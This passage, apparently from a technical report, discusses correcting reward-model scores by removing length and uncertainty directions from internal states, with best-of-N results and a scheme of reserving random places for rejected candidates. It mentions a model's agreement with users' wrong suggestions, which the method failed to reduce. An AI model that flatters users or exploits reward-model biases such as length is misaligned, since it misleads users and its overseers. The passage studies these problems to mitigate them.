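It may be possible to correct the score itself. Reward models represent some features, such as length and expressions of uncertainty, roughly as a direction in their internal state. Fein and colleagues removed that direction before calculating the reward. With 64 finished candidates per prompt, removing the length direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. It also raised best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method needs a modest set of contrasting examples and no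 extra candidates, but Fein and colleagues tested it only on finished responses. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

The main advantage of reserving four of the 16 places for a random draw from the rejected candidates is that the live system finishes some of them on every prompt, including kinds that nobody thought to define in advance. The draw does little to restore the mix of responses. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, it would lower the output's expected final score from about 2.27 to 2.24.
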